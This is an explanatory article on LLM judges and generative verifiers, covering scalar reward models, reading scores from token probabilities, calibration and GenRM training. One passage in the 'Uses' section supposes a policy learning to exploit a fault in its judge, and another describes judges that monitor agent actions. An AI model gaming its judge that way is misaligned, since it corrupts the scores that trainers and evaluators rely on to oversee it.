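# Generative verifiers and LLM-as-a-judge: using a language model to score the quality of a response

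## What is a model judge, and what is it used for?

A model judge is a language model that assesses the quality of a text, usually one written by another language model. The text, or response, may be an answer to a question, a mathematical solution, a proof, an essay or a record of a software agent's actions. The judge's verdict is a number, a label such as "correct", or a choice between two responses. Developers turned to judges because the older methods of assessment each had a serious defect. Human experts can assess open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a response shares with a reference text, cost almost nothing. But Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these metrics do badly on tasks such as story writing, where a good text may share few words with the reference.

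Some judges, called prompted judges, are general-purpose models that receive grading instructions but were not trained to judge. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) originally referred only to these. Other judges are trained for the task. A generative verifier is trained to write its assessment as text, while a scalar reward model has an added output that returns a single number instead of text.

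### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text x, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y with T tokens is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

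Because the draw is random, the same model can produce a hundred different solutions to the same problem, some right and some wrong. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. Researchers can also read the probabilities themselves, whichever token is drawn, and several kinds of judge depend on them.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy generates a response, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded responses more probable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards over all the tokens of a response. Often the only reward comes after the last token, so the sum is a single score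 for the whole response. For arithmetic, a short program can produce that score by comparing the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for most writing, so the score has to come from human graders or a model judge.

A judge can also improve results without changing the model that writes the responses. In best-of-N, the model generates N responses, the judge scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The result can be no better than the best of the N responses, so even a perfect judge can't produce a correct answer when all of them are wrong.

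Self-consistency is an alternative method that uses no judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, extracted the final answers and returned the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. To be worth using, any judge for mathematics should be able to beat this, since a vote needs no training or scoring. But voting works only where answers can match exactly, so it can't be used to choose among essays.

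### Scalar reward models

Developers build a scalar reward model by adding a small component to a pretrained language model that converts its processing of a prompt and response into one number. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) added only two adjustable parameters, which scale and shift the model's raw score for a special token reserved in the vocabulary. Their verifier made a prediction after every token of a solution, which eventually worked better than making one prediction at the end.

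When responses are clearly right or wrong, the training data are solutions labeled "correct" or "incorrect". The usual loss is binary cross-entropy (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024, *Generative Verifiers*). For a score r between 0 and 1, the penalty is −log r on a correct solution and −log(1 − r) on an incorrect one. The penalty on an incorrect solution is about 0.7 for a score of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a score of 0.99. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that the choice made a negligible difference. They labeled solutions by the final answer alone, which is easy but marks some solutions as correct when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right number.

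Most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check against. Here developers show people two responses and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used, connects such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. A single score has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. Some developers also use how much better one response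 is than the other. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) is trained to separate the scores of two responses by a margin equal to the difference between their ratings in the training data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then using human rankings of outputs for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred responses from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

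But scalar models have drawbacks. Pan and colleagues object that these models give a score without an explanation, and that training a language model to output a score can distort what it learned in pretraining, so it judges unfamiliar responses less well. Scalar models also don't use the ability to generate text, which is what language models are mainly trained to do.

### Three routes to a score

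An ordinary language model can score a response in three ways without an added output. A problem from Cobbe and colleagues illustrates them. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? The right answer is 80 dollars. One of their sampled responses assumes that Brad gets 100 dollars, multiplies by four and concludes that Jeff gets 400. A verifier with 6 billion parameters ranked this response above all the other candidates.

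A model judge can score a response by the probability it assigns to a verdict token. The researcher puts the problem and the response in a prompt, adds a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and runs the model once. The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token, so a response with a probability of 0.2 ranks below one with 0.6. The same method can compare two responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) labelled the options (A) and (B), read the probability of each label and rescaled the two to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 would become 0.75 and 0.25.

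**A verdict in written text.** The judge can instead write out an assessment, called a rationale, and end with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can find. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) instructs its judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. This method doesn't need access to probabilities, which some companies withhold. However, the scale is coarse, and many responses to the same question will get the same score, such as an 8.

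Researchers also combine a rationale with a verdict token. Zhang and colleagues had their verifier write a rationale, then took the probability of "Yes" as the score, averaging over 32 rationales for the same response. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, but the solution charged 10 dollars for both together. A scalar model gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier identified the faulty step and gave the solution a score of 0.0015. The researchers chose this single case to show the method at its best, but it illustrates the purpose of a rationale, which is to let the verifier work through the solution before giving a verdict.

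**The probability of the response itself.** For this route there is no grading question at all. The researcher feeds the problem and the response through a model and computes how probable the model finds the response. The raw product punishes length severely. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred such tokens have one of about 0.00003. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a version that averages over the K tokens of the response:

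score = exp( (1/K) × Σ log p(tₖ | prompt, question, earlier tokens) )

Both of the examples above then score 0.9. Pan and colleagues describe training methods that derive a reward from such log-probabilities and so need no separate judge. The number measures how expected a text is, so a familiar mistake may score higher than an unusual but correct solution.

### What the judge receives

Gu and colleagues define model judging as applying a language model to an input combined with a context, which is mainly the grading instructions. In practice, model judges differ mostly in that context. The table shows the Jeff and Brad problem in the four common formats, and the last column shows what a sound judge would return.

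| Format | What the prompt contains besides the problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The response "400 dollars" and a request to say whether it is correct | No |
| Pairwise | Response A, "400 dollars", response B, "80 dollars", and a request to pick the better | B |
| With a rubric | The response "400 dollars" with its working, and three criteria worth a point each: the two shares add up to 100 dollars, the multiplication is right, the answer has a unit | 2 out of 3 |
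| With a reference answer | The response "400 dollars", the correct answer "80 dollars", and a request to say whether they agree | No |

Both pointwise and pairwise prompts can include a rubric or a reference answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes listwise judging, in which the judge sees three or more responses at once and ranks them or selects the best. Many pairwise prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good responses from a tie between two bad ones. Scalar reward models don't take pairwise prompts, so *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, has them score each response separately and counts the higher score as the preference.

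The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scores avoid this growth, but they may miss small differences between two good responses, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a different model is used as the judge. A common compromise is to compare every competitor with the same opponent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one example, Chatbot Arena Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each competitor's responses to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.

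Rubrics range in length from a phrase to a page. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists six qualities, including relevance, accuracy and depth, and lets the judge decide how to weigh them. The rubric in the table assigns points instead, and the wrong answer earns two out of three because the rubric is faulty, not because the judge misapplied it. A reference answer changes the task more than a rubric does, because the judge only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. However, someone must first supply a correct answer, and nobody has one for open-ended requests.

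### Uses

Model judges are most visibly used to score benchmarks. MT-bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the first letter of each sentence, but it could hardly assess the quality of the post. Judges also choose among candidate responses, as in best-of-N, and prepare training data. Li and colleagues survey work in which models label responses as helpful or unhelpful, or filter the examples used to train another model.

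A judge can supply the reward for reinforcement learning in subjects where exact matching fails. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies generative verifiers with reference answers in a range of domains and uses their confidence as the reward. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It receives a question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and replies "YES" or "NO". It does not see the policy's reasoning, which might sway it. The paper uses the same kind of judge for training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit a fault in the judge would also get a better test result. As a partial safeguard, two judges from other model families re-graded the responses to questions outside the training domain.

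Judges also monitor behavior. Li and colleagues describe general-purpose models that check outputs against a written safety policy, smaller models trained specifically for this task, and judges that look for malicious prompts. In systems that act through software tools, a judge may assess whether a proposed step makes sense before the system carries it out. A single harmful action that a monitor misses may do serious damage, whereas one wrong verdict among hundreds barely changes a benchmark average.

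### Origins

The present methods developed over about three years. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and trained a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. At test time the verifier picked the best of 100 new solutions, which let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The following year Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices, guided by 16 written principles. They trained a scalar reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and used its scores to train the policy. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to stand in for human voters and named the method "LLM-as-a-judge". Others had already tried the idea, but without a systematic study.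 GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80 per cent of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. Prompted judges were weaker on mathematical reasoning, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues combined trained verifiers with the judges' ability to generate text. They trained their generative verifiers on correct and incorrect solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues had, but these verifiers gave the verdict as an ordinary token and could write a rationale before it.

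## How is a score read from a prompted model?

A prompted judge has had no training in grading, so the prompt has to define the whole task. A program then turns the model's output into a number. Choices at either step can change which of two responses scores higher.

### The parts of a judge prompt

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade summaries of news articles. The prompt first tells the model to rate one summary on one quality, then defines that quality and its scale. Coherence, for example, is rated from 1 to 5, and the sentences of a good summary should build on each other rather than form a heap of related facts. Next, the prompt lists the grading steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a logical order, and assign a score. The model wrote these steps itself from the task and the criterion, so Liu and colleagues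 didn't have to design them for every new quality. The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a form to fill in, "Coherence:", so that the next token should be the score.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested prompts with and without a request for a rationale. Their basic prompt lists seven qualities to consider, from helpfulness to ethicality, and asks for an integer from 1 to 9. Another version also asks for a short explanation before the score. Markers around the response separate it from the instructions. The version for two responses also warns against favoring a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it.

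A model produces its tokens in order, so an explanation can influence a score only if it comes before the score. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, requested a structured record containing the chosen response, a confidence from 0 to 100, and an explanation. Unless the model reasons before it starts this record, it can use the explanation only to justify a choice it has already made.

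A program uses the output format to find the verdict, but models don't always follow the format. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that small models often left out the required braces, so the researchers removed the braces from those models' prompts. When a verdict was not in the expected place, their program looked for the last position at which score tokens held more than half of the probability. If it found none, it recorded a tie when the judge was ranking two responses and the lowest score otherwise, so a good response can receive a 1 because the judge broke the format.

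### From the output to a number

The simplest method is to read the number the judge wrote. At temperature zero, this is normally the judge's most probable score, and the method discards the probabilities of the other scores. Liu and colleagues found two problems with this. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores hardly varied. The models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

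Their remedy was to average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two summaries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.83 |
| Summary B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.98 |

For A, the mean is 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.83. The most likely score is 4 for both summaries, so only the mean separates them. A is more likely than B to get a 5, but it has the lower mean because the model assigns a 10% probability to A scoring 1 or 2, compared with 2% for B.

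The formula assumes that the probabilities of the scores add up to one. In practice, some probability goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. If those tokens had a tenth of the total, A's sum would drop to about 3.45, even though the relative probabilities of the five scores had not changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides the sum by the total probability of the score tokens.

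The probability of "Yes" is the average of two scores, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. The same calculation works on wider scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that turn harmful after further training, has GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. If the judge assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "30" and 40 per cent to "40", the response scores 34.

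Liu and colleagues tested their method on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. They measured agreement with those ratings using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Weighting by probability raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. ROUGE-L, a word-matching metric, scored 0.165, so most of GPT-4's gain over it came from having a capable model read the summary, and the weighting added a little.

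### The mean against the most likely score

Wang, Zhang and Choi made a broader comparison between the mean of a judge's score distribution and its most likely score. They used four judges (GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters) and two collections of response pairs with known human preferences (RewardBench and MT-bench). A judge received one point for giving the preferred response the higher score and half a point for a tie. The mean did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

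When the judges scored each RewardBench response separately and wrote no rationale, using the mean score instead of the most likely score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from ties. The most likely scores were equal in 17 per cent of GPT-4o's pairs and 35 per cent of Llama's, and each tie counts as half a correct answer. The mean picked the right response in 72 per cent of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69 per cent of Llama's, which added about 3.7 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's. The mean makes little difference when the judge clearly prefers one response, but it preserves slight preferences that are lost in rounding to a whole number.

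Using a finer scale without probabilities did not give the same benefit. Replacing the nine scores with 99 slightly increased ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores, to 20 per cent, and lowered its accuracy to 81.7 per cent. Llama had fewer ties but was no more accurate. The judges still concentrated their scores on a few of the 99 numbers.

The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, where scores above the mean have a shortfall of zero. It is 0.75 for summary A in the table and 0.50 for summary B, which widens the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.40. On RewardBench, the penalty raised GPT-4o from 88.0 to 88.4 per cent and Llama from 79.3 to 79.9 per cent, too little to matter for most uses.

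### What a rationale does to the spread

A written rationale usually narrows the judge's distribution over scores. For GPT-4o on RewardBench responses, the average standard deviation on the nine-point scale was about 0.8 points without a rationale and about 0.3 with one. If the rationale describes a response as clear but shallow, those words mostly determine the score token. Another rationale from the same model might have stressed something else and led to a different score, but a single run doesn't show that variation.

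Because so little spread is left, the mean and the most likely score are nearly the same. Using the mean, Llama was 72.7 per cent accurate when it wrote a rationale and 79.3 per cent accurate when it didn't. Across all the judges that gave numerical scores, leaving out the rationale gave the better result in 30 of 40 comparisons.

This is limited evidence against rationales, because the experiments used one prompt for each setting, short explanations and models from 2023 and 2024. They also didn't average over several rationales, as Zhang and colleagues did with 32, which restores some of the lost spread. Small models often needed the rationale when they had to choose the better of two responses instead of scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for evaluation, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent on MT-bench without it. A rationale seems to help when the judge has to work something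 out, and to hurt when its immediate judgement was already sound and the probabilities carried useful detail.

### P(True) and calibration

For best-of-N, a judge's scores only need to put the responses in the right order, but other uses depend on the scores' actual values. A company might accept every verdict with a probability above 95 per cent and send the rest to human reviewers, which is safe only if the accepted verdicts are right about 95 per cent of the time. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that verdicts given a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time.

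*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, uses a score called P(True). The model first answers a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. A second prompt repeats the question, adds the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option (A). The researchers applied the method to trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming, with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

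Answers with a P(True) above 50 per cent were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. But when the prompt contained no examples of judged answers, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50 per cent. Adding 20 such examples improved calibration much more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long solutions in mathematics and code. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes tend to be ones it would rate as plausible.

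Researchers usually summarize calibration as expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60 per cent, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the error is 10 points. A low error doesn't make a judge useful, because on a test where half the responses are correct, a judge that always answers "50 per cent" has an error of zero but can't tell any two responses apart.

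### What preference training does to the probabilities

Most prompted judges are chat models, which have been trained further on human preferences. This training tends to worsen calibration. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), from OpenAI, shows that on a set of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated and the model after further training was much less so. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in their own models and found it unsurprising, because reinforcement learning pushes a model's probabilities towards whichever behavior earns the most reward.

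They also found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests. The higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that for a choice between two options 99 per cent becomes 86 and 90 becomes 71. The more probable option stays the same, so no verdict changes. The researchers warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no single adjustment could fix, and developers have since trained chat models much more heavily. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence didn't test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Until someone has checked that for a given judge, it is safer to refit the correction on labeled examples from each new task.

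Most measurements since 2025 show that judges are overconfident. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. They could read the probabilities of the verdict tokens for eight of the models. The table gives results for five of those eight models, in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
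|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.3 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4 | 34.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.4 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23.4 | 64.6 | 74.2 |

For GPT-4.1, accuracy and error add up to about 98, which suggests that the model gave nearly every verdict a probability close to 100 per cent, including the third or so that were wrong. The lowest rows need caution because random guessing would get half of these pairs right. An accuracy of 23 per cent suggests that the scoring counted some other outcomes as errors, perhaps unreadable or inconsistent verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before its verdict and still had the lowest error, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make the probabilities unreliable.

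Asking the judge to state its confidence in words or numbers gave a lower error than token probabilities for six of the eight models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a similar advantage on 490 pairs. Stated probabilities missed the true rate by 12 percentage points on average, while token probabilities missed it by 27 because they clustered near 0 and 100 per cent. In one group of pairs, token probabilities gave the first response an average chance of 3 per cent, but it won 31 per cent of the time. Stated probabilities were also too high for some responses, and those with a stated chance of about 69 per cent won only 46 per cent of the time.

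A third way to estimate a judge's confidence is from its internal activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear model, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the judge's verdict was right. On JudgeBench, with Llama 70B as the judge, the calibration error was 7.7 points for the probe, 14.5 for stated confidence and 24.3 for agreement among ten runs. On RewardBench, which is easier, the probe did worse than stated confidence for most judges. A judge whose stated confidence is always near 100% looks well calibrated on a test where it is nearly always right, so good calibration on an easy test is weak evidence of good calibration on a hard one. Probes also require training verdicts labeled as right or wrong, and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

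Some uses don't need calibrated probabilities. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, tries again and, if still uncertain, passes the case to a person. The threshold is set using human-labeled cases so that, with high probability, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a limit chosen by the user. The uncertainty score only has to be higher for doubtful cases than for clear ones. If it isn't, the limit still holds, but the judge passes most cases to people. The method also requires the human-labeled cases to resemble the new ones.

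### Hidden probabilities, wording and repeated runs

Methods based on token probabilities can't be used when a provider withholds those probabilities. GPT-4 didn't supply them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran the judge 20 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability. Twenty runs are too few to reliably rank the two summaries in the earlier table. Their true means differ by 0.15, but the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.26, so the worse summary would score higher about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference would take about 250 runs per summary. With visible probabilities, one run per summary gives the exact mean.

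The wording of a prompt also affects scores, even when the responses stay the same. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell considerably, because even their largest model chose that option too rarely. Wang, Zhang and Choi varied the verdicts that a judge could give when comparing two responses. When Llama gave no rationale, its accuracy on RewardBench was 68.6 per cent if it had to name a winner, 66.3 if it could also declare a tie, and 58.5 if it could also say whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. GPT-4o ranked sets of responses less accurately when the prompt first had it compare every pair. On one test set its accuracy was about 62 per cent with this step and 69 without it.

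Some prompts give the judge more information. When Liu and colleagues removed the description from their prompt, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.479, a larger drop than when they stopped using the probabilities. Since nobody can predict most of these effects, scores from different prompts aren't comparable, and changing the prompt mid-project can look like a change in response quality.

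A judge that writes a rationale at a temperature above zero may reach different verdicts on the same response in different runs. Temperature zero removes most of this variation, but the verdict then depends on one of many possible rationales. Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote shows how stable the verdict is, but not whether it is right. Tian and colleagues ran each judge ten times on every pair and used the share of runs that agreed as the confidence. GPT-4o's majority verdict was right for 49.7 per cent of the pairs, but its calibration error of 47.1 points suggests that its runs agreed with each other about 97 per cent of the time.

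## How is a model trained to output a verdict token?

A developer who has labeled solutions can use the standard language-model training procedure to make a model's probability of "Yes" match the chance that a solution is right. A prompted judge has not been trained to do this. The best-known method is GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. Later designs mostly change what the model writes before the verdict, or how often it gives one.

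### The loss

The scalar verifier in their experiments takes one raw score z from the model, at a special token, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training then applies binary cross-entropy to r. GenRM adds nothing to the model. Each training example is a piece of text that contains a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and a one-word answer. Fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary next-token loss on that word:

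loss = −log p(Yes | problem, solution, question) if the solution is correct

loss = −log p(No | problem, solution, question) if it is incorrect

At test time the score is p(Yes).

The two losses are closer than they look. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training soon moves nearly all the probability after this question onto "Yes" and "No", and then

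p(Yes) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(z_Yes − z_No))

This is the scalar verifier's formula with the difference between two raw scores in place of a single raw score, so there is little reason to expect a large gain from the change of format alone. Zhang and colleagues found that, without rationales, GenRM did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better. The format is useful because the model still produces text, so it can keep learning to solve problems and can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

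### Solving and checking together

GenRM trains on both tasks at once:

L = L_check + λ × L_solve

L_check is the loss on verdicts, including any rationales. L_solve is the next-token loss on correct solutions, and λ is its weight. λ was 1/4 for school mathematics and 1/3 for two simpler tasks with strings of words. Training on solutions as well improved the verifiers on every task, with or without rationales, but too large a share of solutions made verification worse.

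Learning to verify solutions also helped a model produce them. When the researchers added verification rationales to a problem-solving model's training, it more often produced at least one correct solution in N attempts. The improvement was larger on the string tasks, where a program had written error-free rationales, than on school mathematics, where another model had written them and some contained errors.

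### Training on rationales

A scalar verifier produces its score in a single pass through the model. In their ICLR 2025 slides, Zhang and colleagues argued that such verifiers miss errors because language models "need tokens to think, even for verification". To let the verifier reason, they ended the input with "Let's verify step by step." and made the training target a rationale followed by the question and the verdict. The loss covers every token of the target, so with a 200-token rationale and a one-token verdict, nearly all of the training concerns how to examine a solution.

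At test time the score is the average probability of "Yes" over K sampled rationales, usually 32:

score = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, rationaleᵢ, question)

The researchers call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes.

The method needs rationales to train on, and human ones are expensive. For the string tasks, a program could write them, because checking whether a list is in alphabetical order takes a few fixed comparisons. For GSM8K, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them. Asking a model to check each solution and discarding the rationales that end in the wrong verdict still leaves many with poor reasoning, because a model that guesses gets half its verdicts right.

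Zhang and colleagues therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution. They used any sampled solution that had reached the known answer, so the method required neither a human expert nor a stronger model. The prompt told Gemini to act as a mathematics teacher and use this "Expected Answer" to find the faulty step. The researchers then discarded rationales with wrong verdicts. They also dropped all the rationales for a solution unless more than half agreed with the automatic answer check. The second filter guards against wrong labels, including those produced when the answer check rejects a correct answer.

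The verifier's training input leaves out the reference solution because it won't be available at test time. But the rationales still refer to an "Expected Answer" at each step. By imitating them, the verifier learns to work out what each step should have been and compare the solution with that.

### The streaming problem

The earlier streaming problem shows the result. Tim cancels a $60-a-month cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. The pair costs $16, so he pays $26 in total and saves $34 a month.

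The response under test overlooks the word "each" in the problem, so it takes 20 per cent off 10 dollars instead of 20 dollars. It gets 8 dollars for the pair, 18 dollars in total and a saving of 42 dollars. All of its arithmetic is valid and the misreading is its only fault, and the scalar verifier scored it 0.999.

In its rationale, the generative verifier accepts the cable price and the Netflix price. At the third step it writes that the two services cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it, and marks the step incorrect. It then uses the 16 to calculate a total of 26 dollars and a saving of 34, rejects the two remaining steps and answers "No". The average probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales was 0.0015. The 32 probabilities therefore add up to 0.048, so no single rationale can have given "Yes" more than a 5 per cent chance.

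Other examples in the paper are less clear-cut. In one, a songwriter spends 4 hours writing, 2 hours recording and 90 minutes editing, and the problem asks what percentage of the time went on editing. The response divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12 per cent instead of 20. The scalar verifier gave it 0.84 and the generative verifier 0.25, as would happen if about a quarter of the rationales had missed the mistake. The rationale printed in the paper also marks the correct total of 7.5 hours as wrong, then repeats the same sum. Its final verdict is still right, so a filter that checks only verdicts would keep it as training data.

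### What the experiments found

To build the GSM8K training data, the researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems. They kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem, and trained on equal numbers of each. The verifiers were Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. All the verifiers in a comparison ranked the same solutions, so any difference in the results came from the verifier.

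When the largest verifier chose among Gemini's solutions, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73 to 93.4 per cent. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it rose from 28 to 44.6 per cent, although the verifier was trained only on grade-school problems. On the string tasks it rose from 5 to 45.3 per cent, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. The string-task verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six, but their training also used error-free rationales, which are rarely available for real subjects.

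These figures compare GenRM with using no verifier. The researchers also reported results for both GenRM and the scalar verifier on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Both verifiers had again been trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | One response | Scalar verifier | GenRM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
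| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In abstract algebra, GenRM added 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the scalar verifier. GenRM's advantage over the scalar verifier ranged from half a point on the easiest subject to 3.5 points on the hardest. On MATH, GenRM matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with only five solutions, 6.4 times fewer, though it wrote 32 rationales for each.

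Verifiers were significantly worse when trained on rationales that Gemini wrote without a reference solution. They improved when trained on several rationales per solution instead of one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because different rationales contain different errors, so the verifier is less likely to learn any particular error. Larger verifiers also did better when trained on the same data.

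In the comparison, Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted as a judge with 32 votes, did worse than the smaller Gemma models trained on its rationales. Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote the training data but not when it acted as the judge, which helps explain the result.

The scores are out of date because the solutions came from a model released in 2023, but later work has built on the comparison between verifiers.

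### Training on preferences

GenRM needs solutions labeled correct or incorrect, and responses to open-ended requests can't be labeled this way. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses with a known preference. The model reads both responses and outputs a token that names the better one, and the loss is −log p(label of the preferred response). Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this judge doesn't assume that each response has its own score, so it can represent a wider range of preferences, including circular ones in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

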